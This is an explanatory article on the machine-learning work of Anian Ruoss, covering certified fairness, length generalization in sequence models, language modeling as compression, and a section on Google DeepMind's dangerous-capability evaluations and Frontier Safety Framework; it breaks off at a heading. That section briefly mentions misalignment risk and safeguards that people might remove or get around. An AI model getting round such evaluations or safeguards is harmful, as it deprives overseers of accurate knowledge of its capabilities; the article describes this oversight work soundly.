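# Anian Ruoss: dangerous-capability evaluations and sequence models at Google DeepMind

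## Who is Anian Ruoss, and what safety work has he done?

Anian Ruoss is a machine-learning researcher who had joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, by the spring of 2022. Before that, he worked at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, on ways to prove mathematically that a neural network treats similar people alike or gives the same answer when its input changes slightly. At DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), he has mostly studied sequence models, a family of AI systems that includes language models. He has examined which rules they learn from examples, how well they compress data, and whether a network trained to predict can also play chess. With 26 others, he also co-wrote *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper on testing whether AI systems can do things that could cause serious harm.

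The affiliations on Ruoss's papers show that he moved from ETH Zurich to DeepMind. In 2020 he was publishing from ETH's computer science department. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) lists him in Zurich in its November 2021 version and at DeepMind in London in its April 2022 version, though he did part of the work at ETH, according to a footnote in the later version. His latest dated affiliation is Google DeepMind, on 22 May 2025, in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. As of May 2026, the publication listing rankdblp had nothing by him dated that year.

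Ruoss wrote every paper on these lists with co-authors. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and Ruoss is first author of the 2020 fairness paper described below and of later studies of spatial robustness, positional encodings, chess and learning from demonstrations. He appears to have given no interviews and written no posts under his own name, so his views are public only in what he has published with others.

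### Sequence models in brief

A sequence model reads a string of symbols and gives a probability to each symbol that might come next. The symbols can be pieces of words, bytes, chess moves or coin flips. Most of today's language models are Transformers, a neural network design in which every position in the input can draw on other positions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a family of Transformers with up to 31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix a network's behavior. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. Over a whole sequence the losses add up:

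loss = −Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, a model's loss is one bit if it gave the right symbol a probability of 1/2, three bits if it gave 1/8, and zero if it gave 1.

This training can also produce in-context learning, in which a network adapts to its input without changing its parameters. Genewein and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, each from a coin whose bias was drawn at random, with all biases equally likely. The best possible predictor for such data is Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. That probability is 1/2 before the first flip and 3/4 after eight heads in ten flips. A network that matches the rule has adapted to the coin using only the flips in its input. A language model does the same kind of learning when it picks up a task from a few examples in a prompt. Input that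 differs systematically from the training data is called out-of-distribution. A sequence of 200 flips is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on sequences of 100, and a low loss in training does not guarantee a low loss on the longer sequence.

### Proving that a classifier treats similar people alike

At ETH, Ruoss worked on stronger guarantees. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) addresses a common situation in companies, where one party holds sensitive data about people and other teams build classifiers on it for purposes the first party cannot foresee. Those teams may have no interest in fairness. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to give them the data in a form that would still let them prove, for each person, that their classifier was fair.

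Ruoss and colleagues worked on individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment (in their experiments, the same classification). Many definitions of fairness are instead statistical and compare groups, for example by requiring a lender to approve the same share of applicants from each. A lender can satisfy such a definition and still treat a particular applicant badly. Following an earlier scheme by McNamara and colleagues, they split the work of ensuring individual fairness among three parties.

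The data regulator defines who counts as similar by writing a logical formula φ(x, x′) that is true for similar pairs of people and false for all others. In the paper's running example, two people are similar if they agree on every categorical attribute except possibly race, and no numerical attribute, such as income, differs by more than a set amount α.

The data producer trains an encoder, a neural network f that turns a person's record x into a list of numbers, f(x). The aim of the training is that similar people end up close together:

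φ(x, x′) ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ ≤ δ

The distance is the largest gap in any single coordinate, and the producer and the consumer agree on the tolerance δ. Training alternates between searching for a similar person x′ whose code violates the condition as badly as possible and updating the encoder to shrink that violation. A second term in the loss rewards codes from which a classifier can still predict the outcome of interest. Without it, the encoder could satisfy the condition by giving everybody the same code.

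None of this guarantees that the condition holds for a given person, so the producer measures afterwards. For each person x it computes the largest distance by which the code of any similar person can differ:

ε = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞, over all x′ similar to x

Because income can vary continuously, there are infinitely many such x′, too many to check one at a time. The authors wrote both the formula φ and the encoder as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers can solve exactly. This works because each unit in the encoder computes max(v, 0), which is linear on either side of zero.

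The data consumer receives only the code z = f(x) and the number ε. It trains its own classifier and must prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every point within ε of z. If the proof succeeds, everyone similar to x gets the same decision as x. The consumer doesn't need the original record or the regulator's formula.

Suppose, for illustration, that codes have two coordinates (the experiments used 20) and that a loan applicant's code is (0.40, −0.10). The solver covers every race and every income within α, and finds that no coordinate can move by more than 0.05. So ε = 0.05, and the codes of all similar people lie in a small square around the applicant's. A lender approves anyone whose score, 3z₁ + 2z₂ − 0.6, is above zero. The applicant scores 0.40. Inside the square the score can drop by at most 0.05 × (3 + 2) = 0.25, so every similar person scores at least 0.15 and is approved.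 The lender therefore knows, without seeing a second applicant of another race with a slightly lower income, that this person also gets the loan.

If a stricter lender subtracts 0.8 instead of 0.6, the applicant scores 0.20 and still gets the loan, but the worst corner of the square scores −0.05, so the proof fails. The codes of similar people need not fill the square, though. If they all lie on the diagonal from (0.35, −0.05) to (0.45, −0.15), their scores run from 0.15 to 0.25, and the lender approves every one of them. No similar person's code lands on the corner that broke the proof. The method certifies fewer people than the classifier treats fairly because the square (a box, with more coordinates) covers more than the codes of similar people. The share of certified people is therefore a lower bound on the share treated fairly.

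Ruoss and colleagues mention five real-world datasets in their abstract and report results on six. They compared their method with the same system trained without the fairness term. These are the figures, on people held out from training, for the constraints that combine categorical and numerical attributes, as in the example:

| Dataset | People certified without fairness training (%) | People certified with it (%) | Gain (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
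|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24.7 | 97.3 | 72.6 | 0.0 |
| Crime | 6.2 | 63.3 | 57.1 | −2.9 |
| Adult | 47.5 | 97.6 | 50.1 | −2.0 |
| Compas | 30.9 | 75.6 | 44.7 | −1.9 |
| German | 68.0 | 95.5 | 27.5 | −6.0 |
| Law School | 11.6 | 28.9 | 17.3 | +0.1 |

The gain of "up to 72.6%" reported in the introduction is the Health result, in percentage points. The fairness training did not reduce accuracy on Health, but it reduced accuracy on German by six points. The certified fairness rate on Law School stayed low even after training, which Ruoss and his coauthors attribute to the small weight they gave fairness on that dataset (0.1, compared with 10 for Adult). Certification took an average of 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person, depending on the dataset. They did not compare their method with rival ones, which either define similarity differently or contain components that a solver cannot handle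 efficiently. The table is therefore evidence that the fairness training works, but it does not show how the method ranks against the alternatives.

They also tested the situation that motivated the work, in which the producer doesn't know what the consumer will predict. On the Health data, they trained the encoder for one target, an index of how ill a patient is, and then had the consumer predict five other medical labels from the same codes. Between 86.1% and 98.4% of people still got certificates.

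The paper acknowledges limits to what a certificate guarantees. A classifier that treats everyone equally badly still counts as individually fair. Even a careful regulator may write an unconscious bias into the definition φ, and the proof would then cover the wrong set of people. The scheme also fails if a dishonest producer ignores the regulator's definition.

The method was also limited by size. The encoders in the main experiments had at most one hidden layer, of 20 units, and although Ruoss and his colleagues report that the method scales to larger networks, they tried it only on tables of attributes. It does not work on photographs, because no sensible formula on pixels picks out "the same person with a different skin tone", and because the solvers cannot handle networks large enough for vision. To solve the first problem, Peychev and colleagues used a generative model, a network that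 converts an image to a code and back again. Moving along one direction in that code changes one attribute, such as how pale the skin is, so the people similar to x form a short line segment. For the second problem they used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and derives a guarantee from how the outputs behave. They certified up to 90% more than their baselines did. Their guarantee is weaker than the 2020 one, because it holds with high probability rather than absolutely and covers only the variations that the generative model can produce. They tested the certificates on computer-generated images, where the true variations are available, and found that they also held for those variations.

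dblp's *Anian Ruoss*, the entry for him in a standard computer-science bibliography, lists three more papers with his ETH colleagues. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2021), with Ruoss as first author, and *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) concern robustness, the property that a model's answer survives small changes to its input. (A point cloud is a set of points in space, such as a laser scanner records.) *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2022) returns to fairness, with a type of network that can run backwards from its output to its exact input.

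### Dangerous-capability evaluations

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, from March 2024, is the only paper on Ruoss's list that is plainly about the danger of AI systems. Mary Phuong is its first author, and dblp lists Ruoss 21st of 27. Five of the 27 (Matthew Aitchison, Elliot Catt, Grégoire Delétang, Marcus Hutter and Ruoss) also co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, a study of language models as data compressors, so the people studying sequence models in general overlapped with those testing them for danger. The author list of the evaluations paper does not show who did what, and Ruoss's place in it gives no reason to attribute the paper's conclusions to him in particular.

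A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system *can* do something harmful, such as give real help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Whether it would do so in everyday use is a separate question that depends partly on safeguards, which somebody might remove or get around. Developers want the results early enough to strengthen safeguards, protect the model's parameters from theft or hold back a release.

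Two months after the paper, on 17 May 2024, Google DeepMind published the first version of a policy that relies on such answers. According to the policy's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aims to detect when a model reaches certain capability levels at any point in its life, and to have mitigation plans ready when it does. The company calls the main thresholds critical capability levels. The current text, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026 and is the fourth version in two years.

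Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research and development; and harmful manipulation. It adds an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a post on version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) described "early-warning evaluations" as the core of a wider assessment, which also includes a systematic search for risks and an explicit judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added another kind of threshold in some areas, the tracked capability level.

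ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside summary of Google's own document, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The alert threshold is set lower to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Models that Google releases for download pose a harder problem, because Google cannot recall parameters that people already have. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4, a family of such models, went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, with the safety filters off to measure the behavior of the models themselves. The reported result, "minimal policy violations", is about content and gives little indication of how close the models came to any critical level.

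Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish, mostly in model cards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says these cards cover a model's known limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, and that critics saw this as a breach of commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google had reported on the model by July, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers. It rated Google DeepMind's account of biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It gave a higher rating to Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus, which included more than ten evaluations, while DeepSeek had published nothing on these risks for its R1 model. A 2026 review, *Google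 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but found that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

That criticism would be much weaker against a certificate of the kind Ruoss worked on in Zurich. Anyone with the networks, the formula φ and a solver can rerun the proof, which covers every person similar to the given input, including those nobody thought to test. The proof has to be repeated for each new input.

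An evaluation shows what testers observed on the tasks they ran, with the prompts and tools they tried. A model that completes a simulated break-in has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompt or tool that would have brought it out. Results below a threshold leave the same uncertainty, which is a good reason to place an alert some way below the critical level.

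Certificates cannot currently replace evaluations, for two reasons. First, the solvers behind the exact proofs of 2020 work only on small networks, as Peychev and colleagues point out, and the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Second, a proof needs a precise statement to prove. A regulator can write "same attributes except race, income within α" as a formula, but there is no accepted formula for "gives real help to someone building a weapon".

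## When do neural networks learn a rule that holds beyond their training data?

Anyone can state the rule for reversing a string exactly, and a program can check the answer at any length, so the task is useful for finding out what a neural network has learned from its examples. A network that correctly reverses strings of up to 40 symbols may have learned the rule or something that only works up to that length. Testing it on longer strings can show which. Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training.

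In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues asked whether the theory of computation, which sorts problems by the memory they need, can predict which kinds of network will generalize. They tested length generalization with 20,910 models on 15 tasks. Delétang and Ruoss are equal first authors, and the paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

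### Sorting problems by memory

The Chomsky hierarchy goes back to a 1956 paper by the linguist Noam Chomsky. It classifies grammars into levels, each of which corresponds to a simple machine. All the machines have a controller with a fixed number of internal states, but they differ in the memory attached to it.

At the lowest level, the regular problems, the controller has no extra memory. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of b's. The controller needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state at every b, and gives its final state as the answer. This works for strings of any length.

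Reversing a string is harder. To turn aabba into abbaa, the machine has to store the whole string before it can output anything. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so no fixed number of states is enough for every length. A stack, which is a pile where the machine can only add a symbol to the top or remove the top one, solves the problem because the symbols come off in the opposite order. Problems that need a stack are context-free.

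To duplicate a string, the machine must turn abaab into abaababaab. A stack holds the right symbols, but the one needed first is at the bottom, and the machine can only reach it by removing everything above it. With a tape, the machine can write the string down, go back to the start and read it twice. Problems that need a tape of limited length are context-sensitive. A machine with an unlimited tape is a Turing machine, which can carry out any computation.

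### What the 20,910 models learned

Delétang and colleagues wanted at least one network for each kind of memory. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers from step to step, much like a machine with only a controller. They gave some RNNs a stack and others a tape. They also tested LSTMs, a type of RNN that can learn to count, and Transformers.

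The networks were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run across 10 random starting points and the other settings tried. A score of 90% or more counted as success. In the main experiments, the networks read the input and then filled in a row of blanks. Their output was not fed back to them as input, so they could not write out intermediate steps and build on them.

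| Task | Memory needed | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | States only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | Stack | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| Duplicate String | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Bucket Sort | Tape (or counters) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 99.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 53.1 |

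Guessing scores 20% on Bucket Sort and 50% on the other tasks. In the first three rows, the RNNs perform as the theory predicts. There is also some evidence that they learned the right procedures. On Reverse String, the Stack-RNN pushed symbols onto its stack until the input ended and then popped them. But it needed enough variety in its training data. When trained only on strings shorter than 10 symbols, it memorized them and failed on longer ones.

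The last two rows fit the pattern less neatly. Bucket Sort sorts a string of five kinds of symbol, and five counters are enough for that, so an LSTM can do it without a tape. No network solved Binary Multiplication, where the number of steps grows with the square of the input length. None solved the square-root or equation tasks either.

The Tape-RNN's design also helped it. One of its actions jumps along the tape by exactly the length of the input, which makes duplicating a string much easier, and some versions had extra blank steps to move symbols around.

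Taking the best of 10 runs makes sense for finding out whether a network can learn a rule, but is much less informative about whether it will. The Transformer scored 91.9 on Bucket Sort in its best run but averaged 35.7, and the Tape-RNN scored 100 on Binary Addition in its best run but averaged 74.3. The paper opens by placing reliable generalization at the heart of safe AI, and the averages are probably the better guide to reliability.

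### Why Transformers failed

Transformers fit the hierarchy worst. They failed parity, which needs only two states, but passed Bucket Sort, which is three rows further down the table. Delétang and colleagues found one reason by looking inside a Transformer trained on Cycle Navigation, a task in which the network follows steps forwards and backwards around a circle of five positions. The network had learned to average over the whole input, which gives it the share of forward steps, and it has to work out their number from that share. One extra step changes the share by 1/20 in a string of 20 symbols but by only 1/500 in a string of 500, so the possible answers become harder to tell apart as strings get longer. The network scored 61.9%, well above the 20% for guessing.

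The authors attributed most of the other failures to positional encodings. A Transformer takes in all tokens (the symbols of its input) at once and cannot tell aab from baa without an added signal. The encoding supplies that signal, either by numbering the tokens or by marking how far apart two of them are. Training on short strings covers only small positions and distances, so many of those in a string of length 150 are new to the network. The authors found that activity in a Transformer's first layer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at 150.

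In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried a remedy that also tests this hypothesis. The tokens in the five-token string abaab would usually have positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The randomized scheme instead draws five different numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorts them, which might give 88, 412, 655, 1,207 and 1,930. The next time the same string appears, its positions might be 3, 290, 871, 1,544 and 1,602. The positions still give the order of the tokens, but the network can no longer rely on any particular number.

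A 500-token test string gets its positions from the same range, so none of them lies outside what training covered. Its positions are about 4 apart on average, compared with about 50 when only 40 are drawn. The range has too few positions for a string of more than 2,048 tokens.

Ruoss and colleagues again trained networks on lengths up to 40 and tested them on lengths up to 500. Accuracy rose by 12.0% on average over the 15 tasks, and by up to 43.5% on a single task. The score on Reverse String rose from 62.3 in the earlier study to 95.1. On Missing Duplicate, where the network fills a gap in a twice-written string by looking at the other copy, it rose from 56.4 to 100. The networks still failed on Parity, Duplicate String and Binary Multiplication.

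So unfamiliar positions explain some of the failures, but not all. They were never a likely explanation for the failures on parity, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect the answer.

Other researchers have since built on the idea. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw positions from a continuous range instead of from whole numbers. They report better results on longer inputs and on tests of common-sense reasoning. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained their models with a simpler variant, which keeps the tokens next to each other and randomizes only where the string starts, so that abaab might occupy positions 731 to 735.

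There may be no positional encoding that suits every task. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared nine encodings, not including the randomized scheme, and found that different tasks needed different ones. For checking nested brackets of a single type, with no limit on depth, the only Transformer that generalized from 32 bracket pairs to 256 had no positional encoding. No machine with a fixed number of states can do that task. Such a machine can compute parity, yet every Transformer they trained failed on it. This agrees with the 2022 finding that Transformers don't follow the Chomsky hierarchy.

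### Does this put a limit on scaling?

In 2022 the usual way to improve a language model was to make it larger and train it on more data. Delétang and colleagues suggested that their results "might imply hard limits" for this approach. If a design cannot learn a certain class of procedures, a larger model or more data will not help. The researchers trained Transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000 to 10 million steps. None scored above 52.0 on parity. The best score on Reverse String, 61.6, came from the smallest network with the shortest training.

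They claimed these results only for their tasks and training setup. A failure to find a solution does not show that none exists, and they could not rule out that much longer training or better tuning would eventually work. The additional training data also still stopped at length 40.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) raised a different objection in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*. Several studies, including this one, do not explain why a network stops generalizing at some arbitrary length. In their own experiments, adding a stack or similar memory helped only partly. Training with an objective that rewards a short description of both the network and the data sometimes gave what may be perfect generalization, from less data. In other cases it failed, possibly because their search missed the best network. Whether a network learns a rule therefore depends only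 partly on its design.

Altabaa and colleagues also think learning is the obstacle for parity. They gave small Transformers 65,536 training examples of eight bits each. Only 256 such strings exist, yet accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%. However, these runs lasted only 2,048 steps. Delétang and colleagues trained for a million steps and report near-optimal performance on the training lengths for every task and network. Their Transformers evidently learned parity at those lengths but still did not find a rule that carried over to longer strings.

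### Writing out the steps

The scaling claim is about networks that must produce the answer in one go. Today's language models can write out intermediate steps and read them back (chain of thought), and they can use tools. A side experiment in the 2022 paper gives a hint of how much this might change. Delétang and colleagues let the Transformer read its own output as it went along, and its score on Duplicate String rose from 52.8 to 100, although its score on Reverse String stayed near chance at 53.5.

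In theory, written steps remove the limit. A Transformer that answers directly can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle however long the input is. With enough written steps, a Transformer can imitate any Turing machine. But these results concern what some setting of the parameters could do. Kraus and colleagues asked what a Transformer can *learn* to do at lengths beyond its training. Using an idealized model of learning, they proved that with a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, guaranteed length generalization doesn't extend beyond TC⁰, even with written steps.

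They also found a way around this by changing how the steps are written. Every position gets its own label, a "signpost", so that the model can refer to a place without counting. The steps record changes ("from 0 to 1") instead of current values, so that the model can work out the present value by comparing how often each change has occurred. They proved that with both techniques, and a supply of signposts that grows with the problem, a Transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length.

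Parity doesn't need signposts if the model writes its steps in a suitable format. Given 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", one word more than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. It only has to compare two counts to know when to stop. Kraus and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 30. Those using this format still worked at 60, while those that wrote the steps in a more obvious way failed. Doubling the length is a modest success compared with the 2022 tests, which went to more than 12 times the training length.

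Their proof also leaves open whether ordinary training finds such solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives a proof for gradient descent, the standard training method, on the task of tracking a series of rearrangements. This proof, too, requires a set of labels that grows with the number of steps. The paper describes the experimental evidence on length generalization in reasoning as mixed.

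Tools have produced a much larger improvement. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied Mamba, a network that, like an RNN, has a fixed-size memory. They proved that such networks must fail once there are too many possible answers, no matter how many steps they write. A memory tool that the network can read from and write to any number of times removes this limit. After training on additions of up to five digits, Mamba with such a tool could add 1,000-digit numbers. Malach and colleagues compare their approach to the stacks and tapes of the 2022 study, though here the tape is in effect outside the network.

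In both lines of work, the training examples spell out the procedure step by step, whereas the 2022 networks were trained only on inputs and answers and had to work out the procedure from those. Following a demonstrated method to 1,000 digits is impressive, but it is easier to learn than working out the method without a demonstration.

Large language models can be tested without such tailor-made demonstrations. Altabaa and colleagues gave five of them a description of each task and three solved examples. The models failed most tasks as the inputs grew when reasoning was switched off, but GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved most of them with reasoning on, up to the largest size tested, 128. Binary addition was among the exceptions. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many similar problems GPT-5 had seen in training, so this is weaker evidence about length generalization than the experiments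 on small networks. It is still strong evidence that the limit Delétang and colleagues reported in 2022 does not limit what larger language models can do. Their finding applies to Transformers that learn only from inputs and answers and must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

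## What does it mean to say that language modeling is compression?

If a sequence model predicts a file well, a standard method called arithmetic coding can use its predictions to compress the file into a short code, from which the same model can restore every byte. The length of the code in bits is almost exactly the model's log-loss on the file, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models compress images and speech, in addition to text. Delétang and Ruoss are again equal first authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2024.

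### From probabilities to bits

Since n binary digits can distinguish 2ⁿ equally likely symbols, storing a symbol with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, the same as its log-loss. This is rarely a whole number (a symbol with probability 0.45 takes 1.15 bits), so a code that gave each symbol a whole number of digits would waste space. Arithmetic coding avoids most of this waste by encoding the entire message as a single number between 0 and 1.

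Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the word AIXI, using an alphabet of only A, I and X. Before the first letter, the model gives A a probability of 0.45, I 0.30 and X 0.25. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so A gets 0 to 0.45, I gets 0.45 to 0.75 and X gets 0.75 to 1. The first letter is A, so the encoder keeps 0 to 0.45.

After seeing A, the model gives A a probability of 0.2, I 0.6 and X 0.2. The encoder divides the range it kept in these proportions: 0 to 0.09 for A, 0.09 to 0.36 for I, and 0.36 to 0.45 for X. The second letter is I, so the encoder keeps 0.09 to 0.36. The width of this range is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, which is the probability the model gave to the string AI.

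After all four letters, the range runs from 0.322 to 0.341. The encoder needs a binary fraction that identifies a number in that range. The digits 0101010 work because they cover 0.328 to 0.336. The message therefore takes seven bits, compared with 32 for four letters of ordinary text. The ideal length is −log₂ 0.019, or 5.7 bits, where 0.019 is the width of the range. The excess occurs once per message, not once per letter, so it hardly matters for a long file.

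The receiver runs the same model and makes the same divisions. The number lies between 0 and 0.45, so the first letter is A. Within A's range, it lies between 0.09 and 0.36, so the second letter is I, and so on. Bad predictions make the message longer. If the model had given I a probability of only 0.1 after A, that letter would have taken 3.3 bits instead of 0.7.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

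The equivalence also runs the other way. A program such as gzip, which saves space by exploiting repeated strings, has no explicit probabilities, but its file sizes imply some. If ℓ(x) is the compressed length of the text so far, in bits, the probability of the next symbol b is

p(b | x) = 2^(ℓ(x) − ℓ(xb))

If adding an "e" lengthens the compressed file by 3 bits and adding a "q" lengthens it by 9, then "e" gets a probability of 1/8 and "q" gets 1/512.

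Delétang and colleagues used this to generate text with gzip. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and had it generate the next 100. It produced near-gibberish, while Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, produced fluent sentences about peers and their titles. The test is a little unfair to gzip because adding one byte at a time hides how little space gzip needs to add a long string it has already stored. Compressors do better at judging similarity. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) surveys methods that treat two texts as alike if they compress well together.

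### A text model on images and sound

For the main experiment, Delétang and colleagues prepared 1 GB each of Wikipedia text, grayscale image patches from ImageNet (a large photo collection) and speech from LibriSpeech (a collection of audiobook recordings). They cut everything into chunks of 2,048 bytes, because Transformers can take in only a limited amount at once. A chunk of speech lasts about 64 milliseconds. The raw compression rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, so lower is better. The adjusted rate adds the size of the model to the compressed size. The ordinary compressors in this table worked on the whole file:

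| Compressor | Text, raw (%) | Images, raw (%) | Audio, raw (%) | Text, adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

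Chinchilla 70B was trained on websites, books and code, yet it has the best raw compression rate in every column. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and audio.

In their abstract, the authors give lower rates for Chinchilla 70B than in their table, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on audio, and don't explain the difference. Both figures are exactly 4.6 points lower, which looks more like a change in how they counted some fixed overhead than a new run of the model. Fitting the data to a text model adds one such overhead. Chinchilla's input had to be characters with values from 0 to 127, but image and audio bytes go up to 255, so the authors halved each value and stored the lost bit separately. An extra bit per byte adds 12.5 points, though, so this step alone can't explain the gap. Both sets of figures beat PNG's 58.5% on images and FLAC's best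 rate on audio, 30.3%, which it reached on the chunked audio.

PNG and FLAC were weaker baselines than they might seem. LZMA2, a general-purpose method, beat PNG on images and FLAC on audio, perhaps because small grayscale patches and audio cut to one byte per sample didn't suit the specialized formats. Chinchilla 70B beat LZMA2 too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression*, point out that the result covers only grayscale images, and that treating each color channel as a separate grayscale image has many limitations. *LUMI* (2026) explains that to compress images, a text model also needs an interface that turns pixels into tokens and the model's output back into probabilities for pixels.

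Delétang and colleagues credit in-context learning for the text-trained Chinchilla's ability to predict sound. Its compression rate fell quickly within each chunk, so the model was learning patterns from the bytes it had just seen. They consider it possible but unlikely that its training text contained encoded images or audio.

### Counting the model

The receiver needs the model to decode the text. Its 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, so sending them along with 1 GB of compressed text makes the package about 140 times the size of the original, which gives the adjusted rate of 14,008.3%. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla 70B would have to compress about 950 GB of similar text before it saved as much space as LZMA2.

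Language models are therefore good compressors in the sense that they predict data well, but Chinchilla is not a good compressor for sending someone a gigabyte of data. The raw rate measures prediction better than the adjusted rate does, but memorization can distort it, because a model that had memorized a file would compress it to almost nothing. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% on text is less impressive than its results on images and audio. The adjusted rate largely removes this problem because it counts the size of the parameters, which is where memorized text is stored.

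The parameters don't add to the compressed size if the receiver already has them. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text written by chatbots, assuming that both sides share a model. Small add-ons to the model, trained on text from one domain, halved the compressed size. They also tried a method that doesn't reconstruct the text exactly. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafted an answer and asked ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the larger Claude Opus sent back its answers in ten bits. On school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed but a stronger model could solve, Haiku then got 23.3% right, compared with 19.1% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the extra thinking.

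Online coding avoids sending the network's parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and update their copies in the same way after each stretch of data, so the copies stay identical and only the compressed data has to be sent. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) builds compressors this way from LSTMs and Transformers. Because the network starts untrained, it compresses the early data badly. Online coding is a good reply to the claim that neural networks are too big to compress well, but it doesn't help Chinchilla, whose strength comes from what it learned beforehand.

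To see how scaling affects the adjusted rate, Delétang and colleagues trained Transformers of different sizes on 100 MB of Wikipedia and measured them on different amounts of text. For each amount, larger models did better up to a point, after which the extra parameters added more to the compressed size than they saved. With more text, that point came at a larger model size. They conclude that scaling "is not a silver bullet." That is right for a fixed file, but a language model in public use predicts far more than a gigabyte, so its parameters add less to the compressed size per byte. The result gives little reason to doubt that larger models predict better.

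They also looked at tokenization, a form of compression that replaces common strings of characters with single symbols before a language model sees the text. This shortens the sequence, so more text fits into the model's input, but each prediction has more possible answers. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens instead of single characters, the raw rate of a model with 200,000 parameters improved from 22.9% to 19.3%, while that of a model with 38 million worsened from 6.4% to 9.0%. In *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, Lester, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that language models could not readily learn from text compressed more strongly with arithmetic coding, because the output is too opaque.

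### Small models that pay for themselves

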